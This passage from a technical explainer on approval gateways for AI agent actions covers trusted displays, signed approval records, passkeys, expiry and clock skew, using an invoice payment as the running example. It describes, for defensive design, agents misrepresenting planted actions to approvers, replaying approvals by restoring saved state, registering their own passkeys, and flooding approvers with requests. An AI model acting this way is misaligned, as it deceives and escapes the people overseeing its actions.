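arg.invoice:        "2093"           [text]
arg.payee_account:  "ACCT-7731"      [account]
arg.speed:          "standard"       [text]
arg.supplier:       "S-118"          [text]

LOOKED UP BY THE GATEWAY (not part of the action)
Name on file for S-118:         "Norden Paper"
Earlier payments to ACCT-7731:  14

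CONTEXT
Expires:                   10:15
Policy version:            12
Supplier record revision:  57
Digest:                    h1 (shortened)

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
[closed, tap to read]

[ REFUSE ]    [ Approve ]
```

The amount appears as both 18,400.00 and 1840000, because people read the first form more reliably and the digest covers the second. The few lines of gateway code that convert the amount need testing like the rest of the gateway, since a misplaced decimal point would mislead the approver about a valid action.

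The looked-up section goes beyond ASU's rule that everything except the agent's explanation comes from the action itself. It is useful because few approvers know that ACCT-7731 belongs to Norden Paper, so the exact account number may mean very little to them. In the fraud at the start of this section, an approver could easily miss that the display shows S-181 instead of S-118, but would be much more likely to notice an unfamiliar company name and "Earlier payments: 0". The label makes clear that the digest doesn't cover these lines. The gateway can still check later whether the name has changed, because the execution contract records the revision of the supplier's record.

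Showing the approver only a payee's name would be worse than showing only an account number. Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol displays `payee.name`, which the merchant chooses, while the signed payment authorisation depends on `payee.id`. Two merchants with different IDs can therefore look the same to the user. The sample also sets no maximum length for the name and doesn't reveal invisible characters. The fault lies in the sample, since the signed authorisation withstood the attacks they ran on it and the protocol's specification already calls for a trusted display. However, developers often copy sample code. A display should always include the identifier that the gateway will use.

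### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Some of the content the agents read contains planted instructions. The researchers formed 609 pairs, each with one user task and one planted instruction, and replayed the benchmark's recorded tool calls through their gateway. Shortly before the end of the user's task, the agent requested the planted action and described it as the step the user expected.

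When the approver saw only the agent's description, the unwanted action went through 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). With ASU's display, the rate fell to 3% (0% to 11%). The remaining cases were all actions, such as fetching a web page, that the policy allowed without asking anyone.

The approver here was a program that compared the entire display with the one the user's task should have produced. No person is that thorough, and Kodathala and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a display can achieve. They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever the display includes it. ASU's display gave no gain for that approver because it included the agent's explanation, and 54% of the unwanted actions still went through. With the explanation removed, 5% did.

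Showing the approver only part of the action is a poor compromise. One tested design showed just the amount and the payee, the two details the European payment rule covers. A third simulated approver, which overlooks some differences at assumed rates, let through 20% of the attacks with that display and 6% with the full one. The agent described its actions truthfully in these runs. The shorter display failed because a planted email can do harm through the subject, the body or an extra recipient, and the display left all three out.

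These figures come from the developers of ASU testing their own gateway. Irshad and colleagues provide some independent support for the principle, using a different system and different attacks. In their 293 trials of a browser agent on 24 test pages, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% of the time when the approval prompt used the page's own labels. None succeeded when the software rebuilt the display from the pending action.

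Their approver was also a program, and it followed a different rule for each display. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the text named an alarming action the user hadn't asked for. With the rebuilt display, it refused whenever a high-risk warning appeared. The result is good evidence that the software put warnings on the right requests, but doesn't show that a person would act on them.

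### Language models as approvers

Some deployed agents send their approval questions to a language model, so a test on models directly tests the kind of approver they use. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 similar but harmless ones. Each model judged every request four times from the agent's description alone, four times from ASU's display, and four times from that display without the agent's explanation, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

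The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the display. No model refused more than 52% from the description or less than 90% from the display. The models could not have caught some harmful requests from the description, because a description that leaves out the hidden recipient gives no reason to refuse. One harmful request had the same description as a harmless one. With the display, the models did worst (88%) when somebody had replaced a value with a plausible one, such as a similar account number.

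The models also refused 0.16 of the harmless requests when they saw the display, but none when they saw the agent's description. The main cause was an unintended effect of the test's placeholder text. To avoid using real messages, the researchers had filled the message bodies with text such as `<report placeholder>`, and the models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. The models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 wrongful refusals, and without those the rate would be about 0.02. Placeholder text can't explain the gain on harmful requests, because the models would still have refused 0.92 of those even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

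It is less clear whether a model should see the agent's explanation. In this test, removing the explanation from the display changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver for the company's coding agent. The approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's own text can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool results, the approver did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's request.

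The two results are compatible. ASU's explanations were short, while Anthropic added the agent's side of a whole session. Anthropic added the tool results at the same time, so its test doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's words. Neither test found a benefit from the agent's text, so an automated approver should do without it.

### What people do with an accurate display

Kodathala and colleagues tested no human subjects, and neither did Irshad and colleagues. Other researchers have studied people, with much less encouraging results.

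In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them. The study didn't test approval displays, but it is a strong reason not to rely on people to notice when an agent misrepresents what it is doing.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four displays, using 80 unpaid volunteers with 20 assigned to each display. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

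| What the display contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

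Showing the exact arguments helped, but people still approved more than four in ten harmful requests. One reason is that two thirds of the harmful requests depended on earlier events. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so an exact display of the action looks harmless. The approver needs to know what the file contains, and the gateway can show that only if it kept its own record of where the contents came from.

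The study was small and exploratory, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a real approver would see, and that probably kept the volunteers alert.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a much larger study, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and harmful requests were rare. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The prompt accurately displayed that command, but the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic ran the study to support replacing such prompts with its automated approver, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and nobody's real files were at stake. Even so, the low refusal rate makes it hard to argue that an accurate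 display is enough.

### When the approver gets too many requests

In Anthropic's study, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to read plans much more closely than permission prompts.

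According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the survey by Wang and colleagues, most of the 15 systems with run-time approval require it for every command or call. Users then look for a way to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` shows the exact command but not what the script will do.

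Prompting the approver less often helps only if the policy also handles the actions that no longer trigger a prompt. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the approver more likely to approve the next request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the policy required a prompt for every action and in 62% when it required none. With prompts only for amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that now ran without a prompt. The ranking of the policies depended on an assumption about how quickly the simulated approver tired.

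A hostile agent can also overload the approver on purpose, by sending one request after another until the approver gives in or makes a mistake. ASU limits this in several ways:

- Each session can have one request waiting for approval, and each user can have three across all sessions.
- A session can make six tool calls a minute.
- Identical retries count as one request.
- After three refusals, ASU locks the requester out.

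A gateway can recognise identical retries by their digest, but an agent can trigger a new approval prompt by adding a cent to the amount. Merging duplicates therefore helps more against a faulty agent than a hostile one.

Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent runtimes for a limit on the number of waiting approvals, and none had one. In five of them, a single turn by the model created 20 waiting approvals. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50 because it leaves limits to the software around it.

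Limits reduce the problem without solving it. In another simulation, an agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to an approver who sometimes overlooks a difference. Without limits, one of the requests always got through. With limits, the agent still succeeded 0.45 to 0.60 of the time, depending on the policy. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If an approver wrongly accepts a harmful request with probability 0.2 and the lockout comes after three refusals, the agent has three chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

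1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 0.49

A lockout that ended automatically after ten minutes would give the agent three more chances and raise the probability to about 0.74. It is safer to keep the agent locked out until somebody reviews its requests, especially since three refusals in a row suggest that something is wrong with it.

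## Issuing an approval the agent cannot forge or reuse

At 10:00 the approver reads the display for invoice 2093 and taps Approve. The gateway needs a record of this approval that the agent can't create, alter or use for a second payment.

Kodathala and colleagues examined the programming interfaces of ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned yes-or-no value in the run's saved state. In five of them, including OpenAI's toolkit and LangGraph, the researchers restored an older copy of that state after the action had run, and the action ran again under the same approval. The approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, so the restored copy looked unused.

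A "yes" typed into the agent's chat is even easier to fake. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of attacks on agents. In one case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. In another, someone changed their Discord display name to the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access.

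### What the execution contract contains

The gateway fills in the execution contract before it asks for approval, so that the approver's decision covers every field. For invoice 2093 it might contain the following (the new values are invented too):

| Field | Invoice 2093 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | h1 | The agent uses the approval for a different payment |
| Approver | `controller-04` | The gateway can't check whether this person may approve 18,400 euros |
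| Requester | `ap-agent-2` | Another agent uses the approval, or somebody approves their own request |
| Intended executor | `payments-gateway` | A second gateway makes the same payment |
| Nonce | a random 128-bit number | The gateway pays the invoice twice |
| Issue time | 10:00 | Nobody can tell later whether the approver had the authority to approve at the time |
| Expiry | 10:15 | The payment leaves the queue at 10:21 |
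| Decision version | 3, for request R-88 | The gateway pays after the refusal at 10:06 |
| Policy version | 12 | The payment goes through under rules that the company has since replaced |
| State revisions | supplier S-118 at revision 57 | The payment goes through although the supplier's record has changed |
| Permitted uses | 1 | The gateway can't tell a single approval from a standing one |

The decision version needs a request number beside it, because "version 3" means nothing unless the gateway knows which request it belongs to.

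The contract should also name the intended executor, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the company has a payment gateway for each of two subsidiaries. Both gateways trust the same approver, but each keeps its own list of used nonces. If the contract doesn't name the executor, the agent can present it to both gateways, and both will pay because the nonce is on neither list. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires a gateway to compare the executor field with an identifier from its own configuration. If the gateway took its name from the incoming request instead, the agent could supply whatever name matched the contract.

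Schrock also requires the signed record to contain a digest of the policy as well as its name. Otherwise somebody could edit the rules and leave the label "version 12" in place.

The gateway has to protect the whole contract and not only the action digest. If the approver signed only h1, anyone who handled the contract later could change its expiry from 10:15 to 17:00, and the signature would still be valid. The approver's device should therefore sign the digest of the complete record:

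k = SHA-256(JCS(execution contract))

Changing any field in the table changes k and invalidates the signature.

### Four ways to protect the record

A signature is only one way to protect the contract. The methods differ mainly in who can check the record and who could fake it:

| Protection | What a valid record proves | Who can rely on it | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database row that only the gateway can write | The gateway recorded an approval | The company that runs the gateway | Anyone who controls the gateway or administers the database |
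| A shared-key code | A holder of the key created exactly this record | Holders of the key | Any holder of the key |
| A public-key signature | Somebody used the approver's private key on exactly this record | Anyone who has the approver's public key | Anyone who can use the private key |
| A passkey assertion (a signature made with a passkey) | The approver's device signed exactly this record after checking a fingerprint, face or PIN | Anyone who has the approver's public key | Anyone who can unlock the device |

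A program computes a shared-key code from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the same key can check the code by repeating the computation. This protects a contract that passes through a queue or another company's database, because nobody without the key can alter it unnoticed. But every program that can check such a code can also create one. If the approver later denies having approved invoice 2093, the code can't prove that they did, because the company's own gateway could have produced it. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared-key code in their formal model of ASU, the only tested property it lost was proof to outsiders.

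The six-digit codes from a login app also depend on a shared key, but the app computes them from the time rather than the action. They prove that somebody has the app, but not what that person approved. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests of such codes, an agent that changed the arguments after approval succeeded every time.

A public-key signature can serve as proof to outsiders. Years later, a supplier's auditor could verify the approval of invoice 2093 using only the record and the approver's public key. The weak point is private key storage. If the key is in a file on the computer where the agent runs, the agent can sign its own approvals.

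A passkey keeps its private key in an authenticator, which is either a protected part of a phone or computer or a separate hardware key. When the user registers with a website, the authenticator creates a key pair for that site and gives it the public key. To request a signature, the site sends a challenge, which is a random number for an ordinary login. The authenticator checks the user's fingerprint, face or PIN if the site requires it, then signs data that includes the challenge and the address of the requesting page. A lookalike website therefore can't obtain a signature the real gateway would accept.

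The gateway also has to know that the public key belongs to the approver. An agent could register its own passkey for a user who doesn't have one yet, and then approve its own requests. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time token to register a user's first passkey, and the user receives that token through a channel separate from the agent. Synchronisation also needs checking, because many phones copy passkeys to the owner's other devices, which may include the computer the agent runs on. Kodathala and colleagues don't count a passkey on that computer as independent of the agent.

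### How ASU turns a tap into a payment

ASU uses an ordinary passkey, but computes the challenge from the action instead of choosing a random number. For invoice 2093 the process would go like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to make the payment. The gateway writes the action in canonical form, computes its digest and applies its policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require approval.
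2. Because this payment requires approval, the gateway stores it as a pending action. The agent gets only an identifier for the request.
3. The approver opens the gateway's page on a phone. The page shows the stored action and asks the phone to sign the challenge.
4. The phone verifies the approver and signs. The gateway checks the signature against the registered public key, confirms that the request came from its own page and that the phone verified the user, and stores the signed result as a receipt.
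5. The agent asks again, quoting the identifier. The gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" in one indivisible step and runs the stored action.

The challenge is

c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

where H is SHA-256. The tag is a fixed label, `ASU-APPROVAL-v2`, that marks the signature's purpose and format version. The digest identifies the action, and the approval identifier and nonce tie the signature to one request. The grant digest is empty unless the approver has ticked "allow similar", which permits further actions within set limits. The values are in a JSON object because joining them end to end could be ambiguous, as with the invoice number and amount earlier.

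The challenge has no separate expiry, but the signature still covers one because ASU hashes the expiry as part of the action record. Kodathala and colleagues list no policy version, decision version or revision of any outside record among the fields of the challenge or the action record. A company that wants the approver's signature to cover those would have to add them.

When another service has to run the action instead of the gateway, ASU can issue a short-lived signed token containing the action digest, the name of that service, an expiry and a unique number. The service has to check all four and reject a token that has already been used, so it takes over part of the gateway's job.

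### What the phone does and doesn't prove

A passkey signs the challenge c without displaying it. The phone processes c only as a string of 32 bytes, and the approver typically sees just the website's name and a request for a fingerprint. A compromised gateway page could therefore mislead the approver.

ASU makes this harder by preventing other websites from embedding the approval page and by never redrawing a display while it is on the screen, so the text can't change just before the approver taps. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls the page itself. Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim only that a receipt proves the approver's authenticator signed a particular digest. It proves that the approver saw the action only if the page displayed that action accurately.

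Schrock adds an optional field to the signed record for a digest of the display. A gateway can require a signing program it already trusts to provide separate evidence that this display matches the action. Even with that evidence, Schrock doesn't claim that the text reached the screen or that the person understood it.

A phone also costs money and takes the approver longer to use than a button on the same computer. To test what the second device adds, Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted display on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The outcomes were the same in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every comparison based on the AgentDojo benchmark. The three differences arose because the version without a phone lacked the "allow similar" option, so the second device itself added nothing measurable.

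They report this as a negative result and explain that their experiments couldn't have come out otherwise, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. A trusted display on the computer was therefore as good as one on a phone. They argue for the phone based on situations they didn't test. If malicious software takes over the agent's computer, it can also press the approval button there, and a button press leaves no signature to show anyone later. They also haven't tested whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

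The value of a phone therefore depends on where the agent runs. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can run commands on the same machine the developer would use to approve them, so a separate device removes a danger. If the agent runs on a server and the approver uses an office computer that the agent can't reach, the approver is already deciding on a separate machine, and a phone would be useful mainly for the signature.

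### Separating the decision from the power to act

A signed approval is dangerous if anyone with a copy can use it to make a payment. In ASU, a copied receipt is harmless because the gateway checks the request's status in its own store before paying. Wu and colleagues explicitly separate having an approval from being able to use it in EBL-Core, their specification for the step between deciding on an action and running it.

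EBL-Core uses two objects, an Execution Release Contract and an Execution Grant. The contract records the decision, the exact action, and the policies and evidence behind the decision, but it doesn't give anyone the power to act. If the decision was to allow the action, a separate component may issue a grant, which does give that power, but for only one action. The grant starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final.

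The company could give its auditors the decision record for invoice 2093, or attach it to an email, without enabling anyone to pay the invoice. When the approver changes the decision at 10:06, the gateway revokes the grant. The record of the 10:00 approval stays unchanged because the approver did agree at that time.

The disadvantage is that the company must protect another object and another component. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested the design with a small program of their own for one kind of financial transfer. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks of changed data and grant states gave the specified results. They present this as evidence that a program can follow the specification, not that the program is ready for production.

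*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) goes further in limiting the power to act. (Its abbreviation "ASU" stands for "Agent Secret Use", the problem it addresses, and is unrelated to Agent Step-Up.) Many agents hold the password or access key for a service themselves. A coding agent with a GitHub key, for example, may read a planted instruction in a project's documentation and publish private code. Anyone who steals the key can keep using it after the agent has stopped.

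In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), a separate program called the custodian stores the secrets in encrypted form. The agent proposes an operation o, which specifies what to do, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times the custodian may use it. The custodian creates a random single-use value r that is valid for a few minutes. The user reviews the operation, and the user's authenticator signs

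β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where ‖ means joining the parts together and the label marks the signature's purpose. The custodian uses up r on the first attempt, even if a later check fails. This stops an attacker from making repeated attempts with the same value.

Signing also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret. The custodian decrypts it, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent. Someone who copied the custodian's disk could not read the encrypted secrets on it. ASU's gateway, by contrast, holds working credentials, so its operator has to protect them all the time.

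SUDP's signed message contains the decryption key, so the message must stay encrypted from the user's device to the custodian. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory during an operation can still take the secret, unless the custodian runs in specially protected hardware. Yu and colleagues report that their implementation adds less than a millisecond per call. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the protocol has proof sketches but no empirical evaluation, so for now only argument supports its resistance to attack.

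### Using OAuth for approvals

Companies that don't want to build a new protocol may be able to use OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without knowing their password. An authorization server asks the person for permission and gives the program a token, which the program presents to the service. Ordinary OAuth permissions can be broad, such as "make payments".

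Two additions make them more specific. Rich Authorization Requests (2023) let the program list details such as the amount and the payee. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (2021) lets it ask for permission without opening a web page, because the authorization server contacts the user directly, for example on a phone. With both, the program can ask the approver to authorize a payment of 18,400 euros to ACCT-7731. Kodathala and colleagues report that the login company Auth0 already offers this combination for agents.

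The result is still a token. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the approver doesn't sign the details, which come from the program making the request. If the agent's own software writes them, the approver has to trust the agent's description again. Yu and colleagues object that the token then goes to the requester. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever presents it, so a compromised agent could reuse it unless the bank refuses a second use.

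Both problems become smaller if the gateway makes the OAuth request instead of the agent. The gateway can copy the details from the stored action and keep the token, so the agent handles neither. The bank still has to check the payment against the details in the token. Otherwise, a detailed permission is no safer than a broad one.

### Evidence for people outside the company

Schrock objects that an approval is typically a click in a workflow program, recorded in a database that the company running the program can edit afterwards. A bank, auditor or regulator then has to take the company's word for what its employee approved.

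Schrock's EMILIA Protocol (EP) authorization receipt combines the approver's signature with a record that the approval has been used and proof that the receipt appears in a log. Someone with the right public keys can verify the receipt without contacting the company, even after its systems have shut down. In one example, a $2.4 million wire transfer needs two approvals, and the fields an approver signs include the action hash, the policy hash, the requester, the intended executor, a nonce and a 15-minute validity period.

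When an action requires two approvers, an agent could combine signatures from separate attempts. Suppose one person approves a transfer on Monday, the company abandons the attempt, and a second person approves a new request for the same transfer on Tuesday. The agent would then have two genuine signatures covering the same action. Schrock prevents the agent from combining them with a random value that identifies one attempt and must be the same in everything the approvers sign for it. The party relying on the approvals, or a component it trusts, chooses it, so the agent can't reuse Monday's value.

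The signed record can also include the agent's reason for asking, in up to 280 characters. ASU leaves such explanations out of its digest, but they may still matter in a dispute because the signature shows which reason the approver received, though not whether it was true.

Schrock states that a receipt is evidence, not permission to act. An offline check can't show whether another gateway has already used the same approval, so the gateway still needs a live store to prevent a second payment. The signature also doesn't prove that `controller-04` is a particular person. Identifying the person depends on the directory that links people to keys.

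The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and was written by an employee of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., the company behind the protocol. It is a work in progress and expires on 17 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

### When a database row is enough

Much of the protection doesn't require a signature from the approver. Microsoft announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. The toolkit's approval protocol is described in ADR 0030, an architecture decision record (a document that sets out a design choice and the reasons for it). Kodathala and colleagues report that the record was accepted on 11 June 2026, and according to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means that the toolkit already implements the decision.

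According to Kodathala and colleagues, the protocol ties each approval to a digest of the complete action, uses it up at execution and refuses the action if a check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's output in place of a required human decision. The approver signs nothing, and whether the approval happens outside the agent's machine depends on the surrounding software. Kodathala and colleagues still call it the strongest of the other people's designs they tested. The toolkit refused to run an action they had changed after approval or to use an approval twice.

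A plain database row can provide the same protection if it contains the fields of the execution contract and the gateway checks them. The approval record on UT Austin's slides has no signature either. It is sufficient under these conditions:

- The same company runs the approval page, the database and the gateway, and nobody outside needs proof of the approval.
- The agent, its tools and the computer it runs on can't write to the database.
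- The agent can't use the approver's login. An agent that works in the approver's own browser could open the approval page and click the button itself.
- The company trusts its database administrators with actions of this size.

Small programming errors can still defeat the arrangement. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) describes two in agent software for that web publishing system. When the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so a destructive change could happen with no record of who had approved it. The software also had two interfaces for approving actions, but only one checked that the approver had seen the current version of the request. A gateway should therefore save the approval before running the action, stop if saving fails, and apply the same checks whichever interface the approval comes through.

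A company that doesn't fully trust its administrators can add a log in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute all the digests. ASU prevents that by adding a shared-key code, which works only if the administrators don't have the key.

For invoice 2093, a database row is probably enough. The approver and the accounts department both work for the company, which can investigate a disputed payment of 18,400 euros with its own records. With a transfer of 2.4 million dollars, an administrator has far more to gain from changing a row, and the bank may want proof that doesn't come from the company's database. A passkey signature is worth the extra work for that transfer, provided the bank gets the approver's public key from a source the administrator can't change.

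## Choosing when an approval expires

The execution contract for invoice 2093 expires at 10:15. That could be the deadline for the approver to answer, for the gateway to start the payment, or for the bank to move the money. A payment can meet one of these deadlines and miss another, so the company has to set them separately.

### Four deadlines

| Deadline | Invoice 2093 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
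| To answer the request | 10:10 | The gateway |
| To claim the approval (mark it as used just before the action runs) | 10:15 | The gateway |
| To send the action | 10:16 | The gateway |
| For the effect to occur | 17:00 the same day | The bank |

The expiry in the execution contract is the deadline to claim. The gateway writes it into the contract before the approver signs, so the time the approver spends deciding reduces the time left to claim. If the expiry is 10:15, an approver who answers at 10:09 leaves the gateway only six minutes.

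The gateway normally claims an approval a fraction of a second before sending the payment, but a queue can lengthen that gap. Suppose the approver agrees at 10:00, the approval expires at 10:15, and the payment waits in a queue until 10:22. If the gateway claims the approval before queuing the payment, the claim meets the deadline but the payment leaves seven minutes after it. If the gateway claims the approval only when the payment reaches the front of the queue, it refuses the payment because the approval has expired. The gateway should therefore claim the approval after the queue, and check the clock again before every attempt to send.

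If the queue is inside the bank, the gateway sends the payment at 10:00 but the bank doesn't pay until 10:22. Only the bank can prevent the late payment. If its interface accepts a latest execution time, the action should include that time so that the digest covers it. Otherwise the gateway can only send a cancellation request, which may be too late.

### When nobody answers

A lack of response should never count as approval. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they run. It requires the system to block an action that needs human approval until a decision arrives, and to set a time limit for that decision. Errico recommends denying the action if the limit passes. If an action is instead waiting because the system lacks the information to decide, denial must be the default, and the system must never run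 the action just because time ran out.

*Right to History* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, likewise treats a timeout as a rejection. Fatmi also requires denial after a timeout, and ran 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop on one computer, reporting that all of them ended in denial or further waiting.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives the agent an estimated waiting time and lets it continue with other tasks while it waits for approval. But some of those tasks may depend on a payment that the approver later refuses. When an action is waiting for missing information, Errico requires any action that depends on its result to wait too. Errico also limits how many actions can wait in one session, and the system denies new requests beyond that limit.

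An action refused because its approval has expired should return its own error code. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, has separate codes for when permission to run actions automatically is switched off, expired or denied. The accounts department could then see that the payment for invoice 2093 needs a new approval rather than a correction.

### Whose clock counts

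JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common format for signed records, with a standard field for expiry. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* by Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) says that a program must reject a token at or after its expiry time, so a token that expires at 10:15:00 is already invalid at exactly 10:15:00. Programs may allow a small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for clocks that disagree.

The expiry field is optional in JWT, so a gateway that uses the format has to reject tokens without one. JWT programs ignore fields they don't understand unless the application requires otherwise, so a custom `send_by` field for the sending deadline has no effect until someone writes code to check it.

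Suppose a separate payment service checks the contract, and its clock is 30 seconds slow. At 10:15:20 its clock reads 10:14:50, so it accepts an approval that expired at 10:15:00. If the clock were 30 seconds fast, the service would reject the payment at 10:14:40, even though the approval had 20 seconds left.

A leeway of 30 seconds would prevent the wrongful rejection but make the late payment worse, because the service with the slow clock would accept the approval until 10:16:00. A little extra time does no great harm for a website login, but for a payment that the company can't undo, it is safer to subtract the clock error than to add it. A service that stops accepting the approval at 10:14:30 on its own clock will never accept it after 10:15:00, provided the clock is off by no more than 30 seconds. The drawback is that a fast clock ends the approval up to a minute early.

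The gateway can avoid most of this by using one clock both to set the expiry and to check it. If that clock is 30 seconds slow, both readings have the same error and the approval still lasts 15 minutes. Several gateway servers can share the clock of their common database. The gateway shouldn't use the agent's clock, because the agent could extend an approval by reporting an earlier time. Wu and colleagues assume the deployment has a trustworthy clock, and their scheme can't detect an attacker who sets the clock back.

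A slow clock can also make an approval appear to come from the future. Suppose the gateway issues an approval at 10:00:00 and the payment service receives it five seconds later. If the service's clock is 30 seconds slow, it will read 9:59:35. A bug report on the login standard OpenID Connect, *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, notes that the standard mentions leeway for the expiry but has no rule for this case. A reasonable rule is to accept an issue time that is ahead of the service's clock by no more than the known clock error.

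Expiry also determines how long the gateway must store used nonces. A message on an IETF mailing list, *JWT compares client time with server time*, notes that programs can reject tokens with old issue times and so store nonces for a limited period. The gateway can delete a nonce once the contract is too old for it to accept. If it deletes nonces at expiry but still accepts contracts for two minutes afterward, somebody could use the approval for invoice 2093 a second time at 10:16.

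### How much can change in 15 minutes

A short lifetime leaves less time for the facts behind a decision to change. How much this helps depends on the facts. As an illustration, assume that changes happen at random, independently of each other and of the payment, at a constant average rate r. The probability of at least one change within a time T is

1 − e^(−rT)

A supplier record that changes every 30 days on average has about a 0.03% chance of changing within 15 minutes, while a price that changes every 10 minutes on average has about a 78% chance. To reduce the price's chance of changing to 1%, the approval would have to expire after six seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the display.

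Real changes are less regular, and 0.03% is probably too low for a suspicious invoice, because whatever makes it suspicious may also lead the company to put the supplier under review. An attacker who can edit the record can also choose when to change it.

Some experimental evidence supports the point that the length of the delay isn't enough to judge whether an approval is still valid. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied simulated systems that adjust their own settings and use a language model to check the adjustments. With the same delay, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five environments. The paper proposes a separate test of whether an approval is still valid when the system uses it. Such a test reduced the rate of outdated approvals in all five environments, and to zero in one audited setting. The paper calls the test a proof of concept, and all the results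 come from simulations.

The gateway therefore has to compare the fast-changing price with the approved one just before it acts. It can make the same check on records by using the state revisions in the execution contract. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks a supplier after the supplier's invoice has been approved. In their system, the block invalidates the approval even if it hasn't expired.

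### Calculating a lifetime

A company can choose the lifetime in five steps:

1. For each kind of action, measure the delay between approval and sending over several weeks.
2. Find the delay that covers nearly all ordinary cases, such as 99% of them.
3. Add an allowance for clock error if different clocks set and check the expiry.
4. Estimate the delay at which the risk of acting on old facts costs more than asking again.
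5. Shorten the lifetime if anything the decision relies on expires sooner.

The company has to take the measurements from its own system. Fatmi's tests, for example, used approval delays drawn from a chosen statistical distribution, so they can't show how long a payment takes in practice. Suppose 99% of the company's supplier payments leave within 12 minutes of approval, and a separate service checks the expiry. If that service's clock can be off by up to 30 seconds and it stops early for safety, the company should add a minute. This gives 13 minutes, which it might round up to 15.

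The fourth step needs a rough calculation. Let a be the cost of asking again and L the average loss if a relevant fact has changed and the payment goes out anyway. Under the same assumptions about random changes, the two costs are equal when

L × (1 − e^(−rT)) = a, so T = −ln(1 − a/L) / r

Suppose asking again costs 5 euros of the approver's time, and one in ten changes to the supplier's record would make the whole payment a loss. L is then 1,840 euros, and with one change every 30 days, T is about two hours. A lifetime of 15 minutes is well within that. If every change made the payment a loss, T would be only about 12 minutes, and the company would have to speed up its payments or check the record again before paying. Checking again reduces L, because fewer harmful changes go unnoticed, so a company that does this can set a longer lifetime.

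The 5-euro figure may be too low because it leaves out how frequent requests affect the approver's attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often also leads to broad "remember my approval" permissions, while asking too rarely lets outdated permissions stay in use.

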